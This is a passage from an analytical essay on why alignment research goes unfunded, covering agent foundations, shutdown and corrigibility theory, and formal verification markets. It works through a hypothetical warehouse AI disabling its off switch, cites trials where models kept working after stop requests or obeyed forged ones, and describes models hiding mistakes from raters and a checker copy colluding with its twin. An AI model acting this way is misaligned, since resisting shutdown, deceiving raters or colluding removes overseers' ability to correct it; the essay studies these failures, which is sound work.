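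Nemet (2007) found an example of commercial pull in Californian wind power. Tax credits and guaranteed prices cut the effective cost of wind power from ten times the wholesale price of electricity to nearly the wholesale price. Investors put more than $5 billion into turbines between 1980 and 1995. Operators learned to choose better sites and keep their turbines running, and the cost of wind power fell by a factor of ten between 1983 and 1994.

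Important inventions became rarer over the same years. Nemet found 73 patents that later patents cited at least five times within five years. Inventors filed 71% of them before 1981, while California had almost no market for turbines, and only five of them during the boom of 1982 to 1991. About 70% of the 73 covered alternatives to the design that later dominated, a horizontal-axis turbine with three blades upwind of the tower. Nearly all the decline was in patents for these alternatives.

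While demand was changing, federal spending on wind research peaked at $160 million in 1979 and then fell, which may explain much of the decline. The published version of the study, *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (2009), also attributes the decline to uncertainty about how long the policies would last. An investment tax credit went from 10% to 50% and then to zero within five years, which was too unstable for an inventor whose idea needed ten years.

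Later demand seems to have had more effect. Fu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Technological Spillover Effects of State Renewable Energy Policy*, found that American wind patents responded to overall demand from laws requiring utilities to supply a share of renewable power. But it is hard to tell from a patent count how radical the inventions were. In California, at least, more than $5 billion of investment improved one design and did not revive its rivals.

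### Private and social value

A firm compares the cost of research with the benefit it can keep for itself, which may be a small part of the total. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, gives an extreme example. The capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth an estimated $5,800 a course to the world, but buyers paid between $6 and $40. CGD lists several common causes of such gaps: people benefit without buying, imitators compete the profit away, governments bargain hard, and public pressure holds prices down.

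An example with invented numbers shows how a very valuable result can go unfunded. Suppose a firm could try to develop a method for keeping AI systems under control. Development would cost $30 million, take ten years and have a 10% chance of success. If the method works, it will prevent $2 billion of harm. Only $300 million of that harm would fall on the firm's customers, who would pay up to that amount for protection. Rivals would copy the method, so the firm would end up with $100 million. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, while society discounts it at 3%.

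| | The firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Value in ten years if the method works | $100 million | $2,000 million |
| The same value today | $38.6 million | $1,488 million |
| Allowing for a 10% chance of success | $3.9 million | $149 million |
| After paying the $30 million cost | a loss of $26 million | a gain of $119 million |

Society would get back about five times the cost, but the firm would lose most of its money, mainly because $1.7 billion of the benefit goes to people who never pay the firm. The firm's impatience matters less, since the method would be worth $77 million to society even at the firm's own discount rate. Perfect protection against copying would not make the work profitable. A firm that kept the full $300 million and received it immediately would expect exactly $30 million, and would only break even.

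Research can also be worth more to companies than to society. The hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95% effective when the government recommended it for all infants. Finkelstein therefore counts the additional research, about $20 million a year, as wasteful competition for sales. By contrast, the best existing flu vaccine was only 58% effective, and the flu policy probably led to one that was 85% effective in healthy adults. Higher demand increased research on both diseases, whether or not patients needed a better vaccine.

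### Do firms already want what alignment research offers?

Firms had a commercial reason to pay for neural networks, and the argument's third premise is that no firm has a comparable reason to pay for the results of neglected alignment agendas. The best objection is that buyers want an outcome, as they did in speech recognition, and don't care which agenda produces it. An AI company wants AI that behaves well, though the company is unlikely to ask for theorems about self-modifying programs. If an AI assistant deletes a customer's files, the company may lose the customer. A bank will not let an AI system make payments if the system sometimes invents account numbers.

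On this view, the neglected agendas have plenty of potential buyers but no product yet. If agent foundations or formal verification made AI systems more reliable, companies would pay for them, just as they paid for deep networks once error rates fell.

The objection is right for many failures. Customers notice deleted files, invented facts and insulting answers. Companies have money to fix these problems, and complaints and test scores show which fix works better. A company can use a new training method in its next model and charge more for a reliable product within months. A research agenda that reduced such failures would not need a funder to rescue it.

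Some failures may become serious only in far more capable systems. A system might behave well while people can check its work, then pursue other goals once they cannot. Another might rewrite its own program many times and gradually lose the goals its designers gave it. Customers see at most mild versions of these failures, so they have little reason to consider them when choosing a product.

The buyer still exists in these cases, since no company wants its own system to escape control. The other conditions are much weaker. Two methods may do equally well on today's models and very differently on later ones, and buyers have no agreed test that would show the difference now. The benefit may come years after the spending. Most of the harm would also fall on outsiders, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so a disaster that costs the world a hundred times the company's value costs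 the company no more than one that only bankrupts it.

Alignment is closer to early-stage cancer than to speech recognition, because people badly want the outcome but nobody can quickly tell which method achieves it. A surrogate endpoint for alignment would be a test on present models that predicts the behaviour of far more capable ones. Doctors can check a blood count against the survival of earlier patients, but AI developers don't have far more capable systems to check a test against. They can see whether a test on one generation of models predicts the behaviour of the next, which would help much more if failures grow gradually than if they appear suddenly.

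Gradual growth would also strengthen the objection. If every dangerous failure first appears in a mild form, customers will complain about it and companies will pay to remove it. But they may remove only the part customers can see. Suppose a model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. The developer asks people to mark down any answer that hides a mistake, and trains the model on their ratings until the complaints stop. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to hide only the mistakes raters cannot find. Either way, it would get the same scores and sell equally well. A method that could tell which had happened might be worth a great deal to society, but a customer who sees no difference has little reason to pay extra for it.

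The premise is therefore too strong. Companies have a reason to pay for what the neglected agendas promise, but mainly where the benefit shows in products they can sell soon. Training on human ratings is already used in those products and improves the behaviour that customers notice, so money for better behaviour naturally goes to it and to methods built on it. Each improvement also raises the standard that a rival method has to meet. A neglected agenda could still win buyers by doing better on the tests they already use, as deep networks eventually did. But if its main advantage is preventing failures that those tests miss, growing demand for well-behaved AI may strengthen training on human ratings without helping the agenda.

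## Agent foundations and its possible buyers

Agent foundations is probably the alignment agenda furthest from anything a customer would recognise. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, one of the agenda's leading researchers, says she wants a mathematical theory of which kinds of agent are possible and what they can do. The theory should cover AI systems, people and even aliens.

### An agent inside its own world

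Most theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

The best-developed theory of agents like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all these environments. But no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains an agent like AIXI.

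Real AI systems are more like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of parts that she or someone else could alter, and there may be copies of her elsewhere. Her situation raises four groups of problems: how to choose actions, how to model a world larger than herself, how to build a successor that keeps her goals (which includes the problem of tiling agents), and how to stop her own parts from working against the whole.

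A toy problem shows how the ordinary tools fail. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it knows its own program. The usual way to evaluate an action $A$ is to ask how probable each outcome $B$ is given that action:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent already knows that it won't do $A$, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

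An agent that relies on proofs can do even worse than one that relies on probabilities. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about how much it would get for each note. If it finds a proof that the five would bring more than the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the five. The second half of $P$ would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result, if a suitable formal system can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, the system can also prove the statement itself. A proof of $P$ therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the five.

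Nobody would put such an agent in charge of money. The example shows that a system can reason about its own program without logical error and still make an obviously bad choice, and that more thinking time doesn't help.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi is uncertain about it in a way that no observation of the world would resolve. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the theory requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because any true statement implies every other true one. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real computer needs time to calculate the digit and has to guess in the meantime.

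*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the best-known result in agent foundations, treats guesses about whether mathematical statements are true as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The requirement is, roughly, that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount.

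"Logical Induction" requires that no efficient betting strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits by betting against a reasoner's beliefs. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this requirement and proves that any reasoner meeting it has many other good properties. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, the algorithm learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. It picks up many patterns among mathematical statements long before it could check each case. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

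"Logical Induction" shows that a computer program can in principle assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet worked out, including claims about its own behaviour. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, does not make decisions, and has guarantees that apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

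### Why an agent might resist correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent that maximises a fixed goal has a reason not to let them. Suppose a warehouse system's only goal is to dispatch as many parcels as possible. It expects to dispatch 1,000 more if it keeps running, but it estimates a 20% chance that its engineers will switch it off. Disabling the switch would take as long as dispatching 10 parcels. The system can expect to dispatch 800 parcels if it leaves the switch alone and 990 if it disables it.

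The system also has reason to resist correction. If the engineers might instead make it more careful, so that it dispatched only 600 parcels, letting them do so would still give an average of only 920. The system can reach this conclusion without fearing death or disliking its engineers. Rewarding it for being switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because it would still prevent the shutdown if the reward were too small and would switch itself off if the reward were too large.

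The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned this reasoning into a theorem, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent that expects to do better with the shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out how a request to stop can affect the agent. The request is a warning that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. It may therefore stop even if it would otherwise have preferred to carry on.

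An agent that is unsure of its own goal also has a reason to leave its off switch working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a simple model of this, the off-switch game, in which the agent takes a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would have been bad by the agent's own standards. This reason weakens if the agent can get the same information elsewhere. It may then prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. The case for expecting an agent to resist shutdown is therefore strongest when the agent has a settled goal that takes no account of what people want. We can't learn from the theorems how often training produces such an agent.

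Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to eliminate the problem through the agent's design. A corrigible agent should shut down when asked, not stop people from asking, not seek its own shutdown, build only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise do its job. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five behaviors in every environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward, and disasters that the reward function wrongly scores as good.

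The proposed alternative gives the agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are so unequal that success at the task can never make up for a failure on one of the others. In a one-round version of the off-switch game, the best strategy for such an agent is provably corrigible. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, its chance of failure grows at most in proportion to the errors. Someone still has to train a system to score truthfulness and deference accurately in situations it has never encountered. Nayebi calls this an ordinary machine-learning problem, but it may be the hardest part.

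### Two live programmes

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI and the mathematical theory of machine learning and tries to fill their gaps. One gap is how to handle Emmy's problem of a world too large to model. Standard guarantees for learning systems assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true description of the world, which is false for a small agent in a large world. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. The agent then plans for the worst case in everything the hypothesis leaves open.

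In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much reward such a learner loses compared with the best possible strategy. Kosoy's announcement, *New Paper*, points out that the algorithm behind the upper bound forms its beliefs in much the same way as a logical inductor. The two lines of work started from different problems, so the similarity is some evidence that they describe the same thing.

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. But two observers can make identical predictions while using different concepts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to state an AI system's goal in terms of the concepts it uses internally. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell ask when one observer can be certain that a concept has a counterpart in the other's thinking.

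Wentworth and Lorell give two conditions that a concept can meet, which the temperature of a gas illustrates. When a gas has settled to an even temperature, either of two well-separated parts is enough to work out that temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, the details of one part give no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a concept meeting both conditions is always a function of whatever concept another observer uses to explain what the two parts have in common, and that only concepts meeting both conditions have this guarantee. The guarantee holds because the other observer's concept must capture everything the parts share, including the temperature.

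The theorem still holds when there are small errors in its conditions, which is necessary for using it on a real network. It also assumes that the observers make the same predictions and agree on how to divide up the evidence. Temperature fits the conditions well, but nobody has shown that honesty or harm does.

### How the agenda fares as a product

No company seems to be paying for the theorems that agent foundations research produces. AI companies are the obvious buyers, but they want a system that stops when told to.

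Until recently a buyer also had no way to compare methods, but corrigibility now has a partial test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes recordings of AI agents at work, inserts a request to stop, and checks what the model does next. Its 63,000 trials covered seven models, using two coding benchmarks and recorded sessions with real developers. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The worst result was 11.7%, for the openly available model Qwen 3.8 27B. On both benchmarks, most of the models that failed to comply kept working.

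The trials also show that a theory of corrigibility would have to compete with clear instructions and a signature check, which removed most of the failures without any new theory of agents. The check was a tool that models could use to confirm that a request came from their operator. On the harder benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 never failed to stop when it had this tool, but failed 23% of the time in a smaller set of runs without it. Qwen failed 47.5% of the time without the tool.

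This test measures whether today's models stop when asked, while the theory is mostly about systems that can foresee the request and prevent it. No agreed test exists for reasoning about one's own program or for uncertainty about mathematics. A buyer who wanted to know whether infra-Bayesianism was better than a rival theory would have to ask a mathematician.

Most of the results also have no place in an existing product. Nobody could add a logical inductor to a chatbot, for example. The exceptions are proposals that change the reward used in training, a stage that companies already have. Nayebi's five scores are one such proposal. Another, which Thorstad describes, comes from Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, who trained agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. In small grid worlds, the agents learned both this neutrality and how to collect coins efficiently.

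Thorstad objects that this neutrality reduces performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or ten if it first presses a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages five and a half. The loss grows with the value of the longer run, and customers increasingly pay for agents that can work on one task for a long time. This method would make the product worse in ways customers could measure, unlike fast chips and deep networks, which improved it.

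The payoff is also distant. Kosoy wants a theory that covers systems far better than people at planning and at modelling the world, because she thinks only such systems could defend against dangerous ones of equal ability. In the interview, she expected several decades to pass before AI threatened human existence. If the threat arrived sooner, the payoff would too, but there would be less time to finish the theory.

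Finally, a company that paid for the work could not keep the benefit to itself. Nobody can patent a theorem, and these researchers publish theirs, so rivals would get the result on the same day as the company that paid for it. The agenda thus has a possible buyer and, for one of its problems, the beginnings of a measure, but it lacks nearly everything else that made speech recognition attractive.

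### Who does the work now

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned away from this research, it made public communication and policy its priority. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development.

MIRI's leaders considered sponsoring the agent foundations team as an independent group, but *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that they had decided to part ways with it. That August, Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month. MIRI's decision and the search for grants and work had taken up much of his research time that year. Several former members tried to form a new organisation, but it received little funding, and most kept applying for grants separately.

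Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, consists of her and Appel. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her appeal for money to hire a third researcher, raised nothing. In it, she put the group's spending over the past year at about $400,000. That money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, two charitable funds, a donor lottery and MIRI, none of them customers. MIRI still supported her work after closing its own team.

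Others work in universities. Nayebi is at Carnegie Mellon, Thornley is at the National University of Singapore, and Kosoy is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, where her alignment research is her thesis project. University salaries have the advantage of not depending on one organisation's view of when very capable AI will arrive.

Shutdown is now the most active of the field's topics. Biyani and colleagues cite nine experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 on shutdown resistance and related failures of oversight. Most of this work tests existing models rather than developing the mathematics, but it suggests that researchers quickly take up a theoretical problem once they can measure it.

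### A decade of modest results

Perhaps agent foundations is neglected because it has not achieved much. Its best-known theorem was published in 2016 with a warning that the algorithm was impractical. Demski and Garrabrant listed corrigibility as an open problem in 2019, and in 2025 Nayebi still judged that earlier proposals only partly met the criteria. Neural networks were already reading cheques during their years of neglect, whereas no bank or phone depends on agent foundations. The people who knew the agenda best also gave up on it. A MIRI employee explained in the discussion of the June newsletter that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it.

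Defenders answer that MIRI gave lack of time as its reason, which is compatible with the research being good. Another employee, giving a personal view in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the team a "slam dunk" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The same employee said that a separate and much more ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. An employee is hardly a neutral judge, but the claim about influence has some outside support. For the prediction that agents may resist shutdown, Biyani and colleagues cite theoretical work going back to 2008, long before there were models to test it on.

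The field has also had only a few people working for ten years, which is less than the full trial that neural networks eventually got. One would expect modest results from so small an effort whether or not the agenda is right.

IBM's work on speech recognition helps separate the two explanations. IBM kept funding the work while its system was still far too slow to sell. It knew what it would sell if the system got faster, and it could see the error rate fall. A buyer will put up with slow progress if the progress is visible. Agent foundations has no measure like the error rate, so even a sympathetic donor finds it hard to tell slow success from failure.

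Modest results therefore seem a fair explanation of why MIRI and some donors lost interest. They don't explain why companies never took an interest, even in 2016, when the field had just produced its best theorem. It is still unclear whether the field deserves this neglect. Its results so far are genuine mathematics about real problems, but nobody has yet used them to make an AI system safer, and that record does not by itself justify a much larger budget.

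### Selling the by-products

A field can also find buyers for uses other than its main aim. Companies increasingly use AI agents that interact with other AI agents, often copies of the same model, and the theory of embedded agents is directly relevant to how these agents should behave.

Suppose two copies of a purchasing agent must each decide whether to deal honestly with the other or cheat. If both are honest, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under classical game theory, each agent should cheat, because cheating scores higher whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. An agent that sees itself as part of the world can reason that its copy runs the same program and will make the same choice. It is then choosing between 3 points and 1, so it deals honestly.

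In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, working mostly at Google, built a general theory of such agents. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can use what they know about themselves to predict others like them. The main difficulty is circularity, because my predictions of you must account for your predictions of me, which depend on mine of you. The theory draws on *Embedded Agency* and on reflective oracles, a mathematical device that MIRI researchers helped devise in 2015 to handle this kind of circularity. Under certain conditions the agents provably settle into stable behaviour, which can include cooperation that classical theory rules out.

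This is good evidence that a large company can use the agenda's ideas, but weaker evidence that companies will pay for the research. Google employed its own researchers and used the earlier published results for free, as any rival could. The idealised agents in the theory also consider every universe a program could generate, so a working product is some way off.

Progress on cooperation between agents may even conflict with the original purpose of agent foundations research. Some developers use one copy of a model to check another copy's work, and they want the checker to report bad behaviour. A checker that reasoned that it should cooperate with the other copy would be worse than no checker. Buyers who want agents that cooperate well would pay for progress on decision theory, but their demand would give nobody a reason to work on corrigibility.

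Other by-products have the same weakness or a worse one. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes logical induction as a prediction market for logical statements. Mathematicians might pay for reliable odds on unproved theorems, but only from an algorithm fast enough to use. Kosoy thinks her theory might explain why deep learning works, or lead to competitive new algorithms with strong guarantees. Companies would certainly pay for such results, but the results could also make AI more capable before anyone knew how to control it. Researchers who fear that outcome will not be good at selling the work. In Petillo's interview, Kosoy declined to speculate about what would make AI more powerful because she thought the information should not be public.

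The closest precedent is Bell Labs' digit reader, which found customers but did not rescue neural networks. Similarly, a market for well-behaved purchasing agents might create a few jobs in decision theory without helping the rest of the agent foundations agenda.

### What a 2009 result would look like

The 2009 speech result was a small gain, but a company could try the method behind it in an existing product, and the method made different mistakes from the rival method. Agent foundations could aim for a similarly small gain.

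One version would use the shutdown trials. Researchers could train two copies of an open model such as Qwen, one on ordinary examples of agents that stop when told and the other with a reward taken from the theory, such as Nayebi's five scores or the neutral agents' reward. They would then test both on kinds of requests and tasks absent from both copies' training, and count how often each copy failed to stop, how often it obeyed a forged request, and how much of its ordinary work it still completed. The test needs forged requests because a model can score well on stopping when told by stopping for anyone. When it had no way to check who was asking, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in its data.

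The theory's copy would not have to perform much better. If it did about as well overall but failed on different cases, a company would have a reason to try combining the two methods. The experiment needs no new mathematics and no permission from an AI company, and a university group could probably afford it.

These trials leave little room for improvement. Speech recognisers still made many mistakes when deep networks arrived, but several leading models already fail to stop in fewer than 1% of these trials, so a better method would barely change the results. Harder tests would help, such as ones where the agent learns of the shutdown well in advance and can prevent it.

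A correct prediction would be more impressive than a better score. If the theory implied that a certain training method would keep one generation of models obedient but fail with the next, and it then did, that would be a step towards the surrogate endpoint that alignment lacks. *Natural Latents* could support a similar test. Researchers would use it to forecast which concepts a new model will share with the old one, and then look inside the new model to check. A company could use a reliable forecast straight away to tell which of its tools for reading a model's internals would still work after the next upgrade. Developers now release new models every few months, so neither test would take long once someone had derived a definite prediction from the theory.

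## Formal verification and its partial market

Some customers have paid for formal verification for about thirty years. But people use the term for four different jobs, and a delivery drone could need all of them. First, engineers might prove that the drone's processor divides correctly and that its flight software never crashes. Second, if an AI assistant wrote a new route planner, they might prove that the planner does what they asked for. Third, they might try to prove that the neural network that spots people in camera images won't miss someone because the image is slightly darker. Fourth, they might try to prove that the drone won't injure anybody when an AI system chooses its actions.

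Most customers for formal verification want correct chips and code, but the alignment agenda needs a guarantee that a system won't injure people, or something like it for AI systems with a much wider range of tasks than parcel delivery.

### Chips, clouds and kernels

In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor found that it got some divisions slightly wrong, because a table inside the chip lacked a few entries. Intel set aside $475 million to replace the faulty processors. Intel and its rival AMD then began using machine-checked proofs for their arithmetic circuits. Chip makers are close to ideal customers for formal verification, because they can't easily repair a circuit after selling it and everyone agrees on what division should do.

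Cloud computing companies have a different reason to use formal verification. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), one-in-a-million events happen every second. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) quotes AWS engineers who found testing inadequate for catching subtle design errors because their systems can be in an astronomical number of states. The engineers turned to model checking, which examines every state that a simplified model of the design can reach. AWS also employs Leo de Moura, who created Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lorica (2026) interviews him in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

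Proving that a whole program is correct takes much more work. The standard example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, the group verified 7,500 of its roughly 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took 200,000 lines, about 27 for each verified line of code. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine.

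Ordinary use had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. But verified software takes a lot of work to change. One new feature altered less than 5% of the kernel's code, and the group needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again. Apple has also verified a cryptography library, and Inc. Russia reports that Apple's engineers have to be conservative about updates because the audits take so long.

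### Verified software under attack

A proof depends on assumptions, so a buyer may reasonably ask whether verified software withstands deliberate attack. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It gave professional attackers six weeks with each of several vehicles, and supplied the source code and documents. At the start, the attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator.

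Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of a large class of memory errors and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and could not break in.

For the next round, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two compartments. One held the verified code that mattered for security. The other held the ordinary operating system Linux and a camera application that nobody had verified. DARPA gave the attackers full control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it. They destroyed the camera application during a flight, but they could not get out of the compartment, and the quadcopter flew on normally. They also failed against a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, and its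 safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The attackers failed for six weeks, but that doesn't show that nobody could succeed. Some of the people who reported these results also worked for DARPA. Still, the attackers had the same time and access before and after the changes, which makes this unusually good evidence that proofs can keep out real attackers. The compartments also show how to save money, because a small verified part can protect a vehicle that still runs a lot of unverified code.

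The market for formal verification stayed small. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide, and they list the time that proofs add to development as another obstacle. Tools that require less work spread more easily. Facebook built one that checks a programmer's change in under ten minutes, but it can rule out only two common kinds of error.

### Proofs for AI-written code

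AI systems can now write code faster than people can review it, so verification companies have a new product to sell. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reported that investors had valued Axiom, a year-old company with about 20 employees, at $1.6 billion. Its rival Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion four months earlier, according to SVDaily's *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025). Both companies started with software that proves mathematical theorems.

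Other companies have followed. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, describes a company whose tools will check code in many programming languages. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, covers a much smaller company in London. Business Standard's *Pramaana Labs raises $27 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures* describes the same methods applied beyond code, to questions about tax, medicine and finance. In BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*, Midas's founders go further and promise to verify AI models and their reasoning.

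| Company | Latest funding round | What it offers to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom | $200 million, March 2026 | AI-written code | The Indian Express |
| Harmonic | $120 million, November 2025 | C programs and chip designs | SVDaily |
| &Truth | $70 million, October 2026 | Code against formal requirements | Kim |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million, June 2026 | Answers that should follow from written rules | Business Standard |
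| Midas | $10 million, February 2026 | AI models, training data and outputs | BetaNews |
| Sequent | $2.2 million, November 2026 | Software against its safety rules | Dina |

These rounds total about $430 million. The money comes from investors, so it reflects what they expect customers to pay, and they may be wrong. There is less evidence about the customers. Harmonic's system has been able to check C programs and chip designs since October 2026. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* names one user, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D, which said the system rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours. Inc. Russia reports that chip makers including Nvidia are testing the product, though Nvidia's venture capital arm has also invested in Harmonic.

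Verification companies also have to compete with ordinary testing and review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a comparison Anthropic ran on 21 known bugs. A model found 11 of them by reviewing the code and eight by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. When the researchers told the model which rule each program was supposed to obey, review found 20 and the informal proofs found all 21. Part of the improvement may have come from the hint, since the rule supplied was the one that the bug broke. But the result fits a common view among researchers that the hard part is increasingly saying what a program should do.

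### Writing down what the customer wants

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this example to show that a proof is no help until the user has chosen between the two meanings, because only the user can say whether a specification is right.

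Experts also make mistakes about specifications. In another of Lahiri's examples, the task was to find the elements that two lists share. An AI model wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers rated this specification as strong, even though a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

One remedy is to show the user examples on which the candidate programs disagree. In a small study with 15 professional developers, a tool that did this raised the share of AI-written code they correctly judged from 40% to 84%. The need for such tools should grow, because AI systems are getting better at writing the proofs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) therefore uses 581 tasks to test whether AI agents can turn an informal description of a programming problem into a formal specification.

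Some useful specifications require almost no knowledge of what the customer wants. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report AI-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They took their specifications from existing tests. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs show that 239 entry points to these libraries will not crash under stated conditions. Almost every customer wants a program that doesn't crash, but a program can meet that specification and still do the wrong thing, such as a photo editor that turns every picture upside down.

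The proof may also leave out something that the program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher tested a verified file-compression program with large numbers of unusual inputs and found a memory error in Lean's own supporting software, which the proof had assumed to be correct. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run a verification company, warn that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Customers can accept these weaknesses if verified code is still much better than what they would otherwise buy.

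### Neural networks

It is harder to say what a neural network should do, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned weights. Researchers therefore usually try to prove something narrow about its inputs and outputs. For an image $x$, they may try to prove that every sufficiently similar image $x'$ gets the same label:

$$\text{if } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \text{ then } f(x') = f(x)$$

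Here $f(x)$ is the label the network gives to image $x$, $\|x' - x\|$ measures the difference between images $x$ and $x'$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the proof covers.

No test could try every such image, so a verifier can work with ranges of values instead. Suppose one unit doubles its first input, subtracts its second, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the first input is between 1 and 1.1 and the second is between 0.5 and 0.6, the output must be between 1.4 and 1.7. The verifier repeats this through every layer to get a range for each label's final score. If one label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, the network must choose that label for all of these images.

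The calculated ranges usually get wider from layer to layer, so in a large network this method often fails to prove things that are true. An exact method can check two cases for each unit, one where it outputs zero and one where it doesn't. But if just 50 units could be in either case, there are about a million billion combinations.

The property is also weak. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian in an image, a valid proof may guarantee that it will also miss her in every slightly darker version of that image. Car and aircraft makers might pay for such proofs as part of a safety case, but they would still need other evidence that the network's original output was correct.

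Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for very large models that proves which model produced a given reply. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, where it needed about 72 times as much computing per processor as ordinary use. Customers could use such a proof to check that a supplier had not switched them to a cheaper model. The proof would not show whether the reply was safe, and it would be equally valid if the reply explained how to poison someone.

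### Guaranteed safe AI, step by step

The most ambitious use of formal verification is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It aims to provide guarantees about how an AI system's actions affect the world. The delivery drone example shows how its three parts would work together.

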